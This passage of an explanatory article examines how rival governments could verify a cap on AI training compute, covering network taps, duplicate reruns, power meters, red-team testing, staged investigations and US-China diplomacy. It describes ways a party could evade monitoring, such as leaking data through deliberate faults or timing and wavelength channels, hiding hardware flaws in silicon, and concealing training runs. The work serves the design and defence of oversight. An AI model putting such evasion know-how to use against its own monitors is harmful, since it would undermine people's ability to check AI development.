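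An article in Lawfare explains the underlying technique. The owner runs an agreed program on private data and gives the verifier the result, along with proof that the right program processed the right data. For a compute cap, this could work as follows:

1. The two governments agree on a question, such as whether a declared job used more than 10^24 FLOP for training, and on the exact form of the answer.
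2. Both examine the program that will answer it.
3. The program runs on the owner's records inside the data centre.
4. Only the answer leaves, and both sides see it.

In Cankaya's design, only hashes and verdicts leave the building. The owner's data stays inside, including any encrypted copies. The verdict might repeat the hashes that the verifier chose to check if the work was legal, or it could indicate which hashes were suspicious if something was wrong.

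The agreed facts may still be sensitive. A competitor could learn a good deal about a company's progress from a list of every training run with its date and size, but very little from a statement that no run exceeded the cap. A compute cap helps because a yes or no answer about compliance is often enough.

Faults can also reveal information. If the verifier's computer deliberately gives a wrong result, the sealed room produces no verdict, and the verifier can use the missing verdict to signal one bit (a yes or a no). Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults. Leaking a typical encryption key would take 256 faults, so a low maximum would make stealing data this way very slow.

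The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already support the technique on a limited scale for less sensitive computations. For the most sensitive ones, it thinks governments would first have to invest seriously in securing data centres and verification equipment.

### Why neither side would rely on the other's chips

Private data stay private only if the computers that process them do exactly what both sides expect, and no government could be sure of this with a rival's chips. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. Because they added no components and left the layout unchanged, the flaw was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and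 Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This suspicion already affects trade, as when China questioned Nvidia about back doors.

Cankaya therefore proposes that each side repeat the important calculations on its own hardware and compare results with the other, which avoids the need for a powerful chip that both rivals trust. If the verifier supplies a network tap, the owner recalculates the tap's hashes to check them, but the tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. The owner's device therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends the hashes on at different times. A splitter on the fibre returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier, which can check whether the device altered the hashes.

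The two sides would only need to trust parts simple enough for both to inspect, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures. A basic splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If that isn't enough, the two sides could make the parts easy to swap, so that either could take one to a laboratory without warning.

This approach still requires each side to have computers it trusts. Cankaya says governments should distrust any processor that was not made and assembled in their own country, even after an inspection. Taken literally, that would rule out most Nvidia chips for the United States, because a Taiwanese company makes the processors. The sealed room might need only three racks, though, so a government could take far more care with them than with an entire data centre.

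Other researchers are still pursuing shared hardware. In one of Harack's schemes, a data centre that both sides have verified would run privacy-preserving computations for them. The FlexHEG project aims for a guarantee processor with a public design. Either approach might eventually need less equipment and fewer guards than duplicate checks do. But both require proof that a complicated machine contains nothing hidden, which nuclear researchers have so far failed to provide.

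Cankaya also argues that the system does not have to be perfect, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement must keep its cheating secret. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a government fears discovery ten times as much as it values a secret training run, a chance of detection just over 10 per cent should deter it. The government could practise on a copy of the equipment, but it would have to defeat every layer of the real system at the same time.

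The weak point is the penalty for being caught, which depends on how other states would respond. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify a response to violations or say what would make it a deterrent. The expected gain could also be enormous if a government believed that one secret run would give it a lasting military advantage, and even a high chance of detection might not deter it then.

### Telling a malfunction from cheating

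A failed check, such as a hash mismatch, doesn't by itself show whether the owner lied, a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software made a mistake. An owner who had cheated would blame a fault, and this would be plausible because large data centres have many real ones.

Diplomats would therefore have to deal with false alarms routinely. Even the one-day test of a building's power meter would produce about 31 a year across the 86 large data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in September. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when governments act on ambiguous technical evidence.

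Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a staged procedure for investigating unexplained failures. The owner would disclose more information at each stage, until the investigators could attribute the failure to a technical error or deliberate cheating. Most cases would presumably end early, with little exposure of secrets.

However, Cankaya leaves the stages open and asks experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for suggestions. Nuclear safeguards offer a partial model. Inspectors ask a state to explain an anomaly and may then request more access, and the IAEA's board can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council. This process can take months or years, and a forbidden training run could finish long before it ends.

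The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off hardware that nobody can verify. This rule would work faster and would not require an accusation. It would stop a forbidden run while the investigation continued, but a false alarm could cost an innocent owner millions of dollars a day. The parties would have to decide how much evidence justifies a shutdown and whether to switch off a whole site or only the pods in question. They would also have to guard against a verifier that raised alarms to slow down a competitor.

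### Which agreements look verifiable

Harack's 2025 report is fairly optimistic about verification. Its main finding is that states could verify many international AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. It rates six examples.

| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
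| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that states could already verify involve sharing something, which resembles what they have done under earlier treaties. A training cap would instead regulate data-centre computations, which the report rates as unverifiable in 2025, so the headline finding is less encouraging for a pause than it sounds.

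Harack predicts that a few years of serious work could change this, and deliberately makes unfavourable assumptions in doing so. These are that developers can spread training across small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms rapidly reduce the computation needed, and that a treaty has to cover secret military work. If any of these is wrong, verification should be easier. Governments would still have to design special hardware for data centres, install it and build the jointly verified facility, and the prediction depends on somebody starting that work.

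### How ready the tools are

In its *Verification SitRep*, Amodo grades progress on the components needed for taps and reruns. Lucid Computing summarises the results:

| Component | Progress |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for repeating and classifying AI work | Significant progress |
| Security of the computers that repeat the work | Not on track |
| Reporting of results to the verifier | Not on track |
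| Assurance that taps are correctly installed | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
| Attempts by outsiders to defeat the reruns | Not started |

Researchers have made most progress on the parts they can develop on ordinary computers. This is worrying because the parts that lag behind are the ones that would make the system trustworthy in a rival's building. An accurate method for repeating AI work is of little use if the owner can bypass the tap or tamper with the computers that repeat the work.

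Lucid's testbed addresses some of these gaps. It runs alongside the normal work of a government-funded research institute in Europe, on two servers with eight H100s each. Over 18 months, Lucid plans to test claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them, and which model is loaded.

In each server, a small control board starts first, checks the firmware and signs readings of power use. The server's processors provide attestations of the software and the model, while a special network card limits and records traffic. Another computer compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can remove one from the middle of the chain undetected. The network card keeps only measurements of the traffic, never a full copy, so the first version is less intrusive than Cankaya's design. But it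 depends on security features in commercial chips, which Cankaya would not expect a rival state to trust.

The most useful feature is probably the independent red team, which will try to defeat the system by attacking the attestations, power readings and network controls, and by physical tampering. The institute controls the tests, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. Lucid and the institute agreed to publish the results, whether good or bad. This is a much stronger test than one a company designs for its own product, although the institute's researchers have far fewer resources than a hostile government.

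Lucid has set these targets:

- estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent
- detect any unauthorised move of the chips
- detect network traffic above the approved limit
- fix every serious security flaw found during the tests

A 10 per cent error would be reasonable for a first prototype but far too large for a strict cap. At the New Carlisle data centre, it would amount to about 82,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold in less than nine hours. The testbed might be more useful for finding weaknesses than for measuring how much training took place.

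Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to expand the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest part will be installing so many devices correctly. The system can't detect undeclared chips, and it reduces hidden communication channels without eliminating them. Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. It hopes to publish designs and methods of attack that others can use, whichever rules governments eventually choose.

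### Espionage, surveillance and control

Even a verification system that passed every test could do harm, because the foreign government might use its access to spy. Cankaya assumes that it would try to steal weights, code and training data with help from its own companies. It could also attack the equipment or recruit inspectors or guards. One proposed defence is to form teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Spying through inspections has a precedent, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams looking for Iraq's weapons.

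The risk of state surveillance comes mainly from systems that do more than check a cap. Cankaya's design keeps an archive of original data, which makes cheating riskier because nobody knows what future software will find in it. But the archive would also contain customers' conversations, and the two governments could agree to search it for anything they liked. The duplicate checks protect each government from the other, but they would not protect citizens if both governments wanted the same information.

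A verifier who only needs to enforce a cap could avoid much of the loss of privacy by using interconnect limits and building meters, which do not require anyone to store conversations. But these methods are easier to evade or less precise, so a government that chose them would accept weaker verification in return for more privacy.

Concentrated power is hard to avoid, because a coalition that could stop unauthorised training everywhere could also decide who may build advanced AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would make those decisions for many other countries. Some of the proposed hardware would let the coalition disable chips remotely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse verification mechanisms, and that research on them could also help evaders. Requiring several governments to approve each rule would make abuse harder,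 but not if those governments had the same interests.

### A joint paper and a Cold War precedent

Despite these concerns, scholars from the rival countries have started working on the problem together. In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 12 researchers from China, the United States and Europe. It draws lessons from past cooperation and discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. For example, the goal of slowing AI development is too vague for an inspector to check, but it could become the claim that no training run at a particular site used more than 10^24 FLOP.

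Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. These seem to correspond roughly to inspections and audits, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring equipment in data centres. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they present none as ready for a treaty. They also say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with officials and industry.

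They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. The Cold War provides a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988, each invited the other's scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

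The two countries could run a similar experiment on AI chips without first agreeing on a treaty, by testing taps or meters on a small cluster that contained no secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also describes verification as a suitable subject for joint research. Such work carries less risk than many other kinds of AI research because a better way to check a computation does not necessarily help anyone build a more powerful model.

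### What Trump and Xi agreed

Official talks are at a much earlier stage. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI safety as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that the United States had made no matching statement. It predicted that suspicion about each side's intentions, and about access and verification, would make the talks fragile.

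In September, US and Chinese officials met in New York and agreed to continue their talks. They also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xi then visited Washington, where he urged Trump to adopt safeguards. Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, but says analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Such a channel could one day help the two governments discuss a false alarm from a data centre.

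The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

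None of these announcements limits training or gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre. The promise about military decisions also concerns the area that Harack considers hardest to verify. Counting chips is much easier for an inspector than proving that a person will make the decision to use a weapon. The promise may still be worth having, since neither country wants an accidental war, but it does little to help verify a pause.

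The dispute over chips makes cooperation harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Export controls also give China a reason not to declare all its hardware, because a complete register would include smuggled chips. The United States would probably have to promise not to use the register against China's suppliers.

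Verification could help governments overcome some of this distrust. Harack compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each refuses for fear that the other will cheat. Cankaya and colleagues quote the American vice-president, JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might carry on. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agreement could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In Wagman's view, restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

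Reliable tools would make that confidence easier to achieve, but governments would still have to want an agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unresolved issue.
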